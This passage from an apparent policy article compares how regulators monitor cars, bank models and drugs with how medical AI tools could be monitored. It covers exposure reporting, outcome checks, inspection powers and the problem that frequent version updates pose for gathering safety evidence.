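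| Power to inspect | Regulator inspects manufacturers | Regulator can demand companies' data | Supervisors examine the bank that uses the model | Regulator inspects manufacturers but rarely hospitals |
| Product changes | Seldom | Often | Sometimes | Often, and hospitals choose their own settings |

Exposure data are the easiest part to copy. A bank knows every loan its model scored, and a hospital could know every scan its tool analysed, because computers do both jobs. Regulators should require companies to share such figures instead of waiting for volunteers. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash rate because it publishes its mileage, but they can't check the rates of car companies that keep theirs secret. An AI manufacturer could report the number of patients whose scans its tool analysed each month, by version and hospital.

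Monitoring methods that depend on clear outcomes are much harder to transfer to AI. A crash leaves a damaged car, but when an AI tool misses a bleed on a scan, the records may not show it. Banks compare forecasts with outcomes, and a hospital can do the same for a model that predicts death within 90 days, because it can check who died. This method does not suit a tool that reads scans unless experts re-read some of the scans that the tool passed as normal.

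The power to inspect depends largely on law. Bank supervisors can examine how a bank uses a model it bought, but the FDA concentrates on the manufacturer. A hospital can still voluntarily have a product validated by someone who did not choose it and can have it switched off. Banking's exemption for smaller institutions is a poor model for hospitals. A small bank may hold a small share of the country's loans, but a missed bleed is as dangerous to a patient in a small hospital as in a large one. Small hospitals need shared testing more than an exemption.

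Frequent updates are the biggest obstacle to monitoring AI tools the way drugs are monitored, because evidence about an old version may not apply to the new one. Suppose a hospital wants to show that a head-scan tool causes a particular serious error in fewer than one in 10,000 scans. It needs about 30,000 scans without that error, which takes 18 months at 20,000 scans a year. If the manufacturer releases a new version every six months, the hospital will never finish. Twenty hospitals of that size using the same version could finish in about four weeks if they all record the version and look for the error in the same way.
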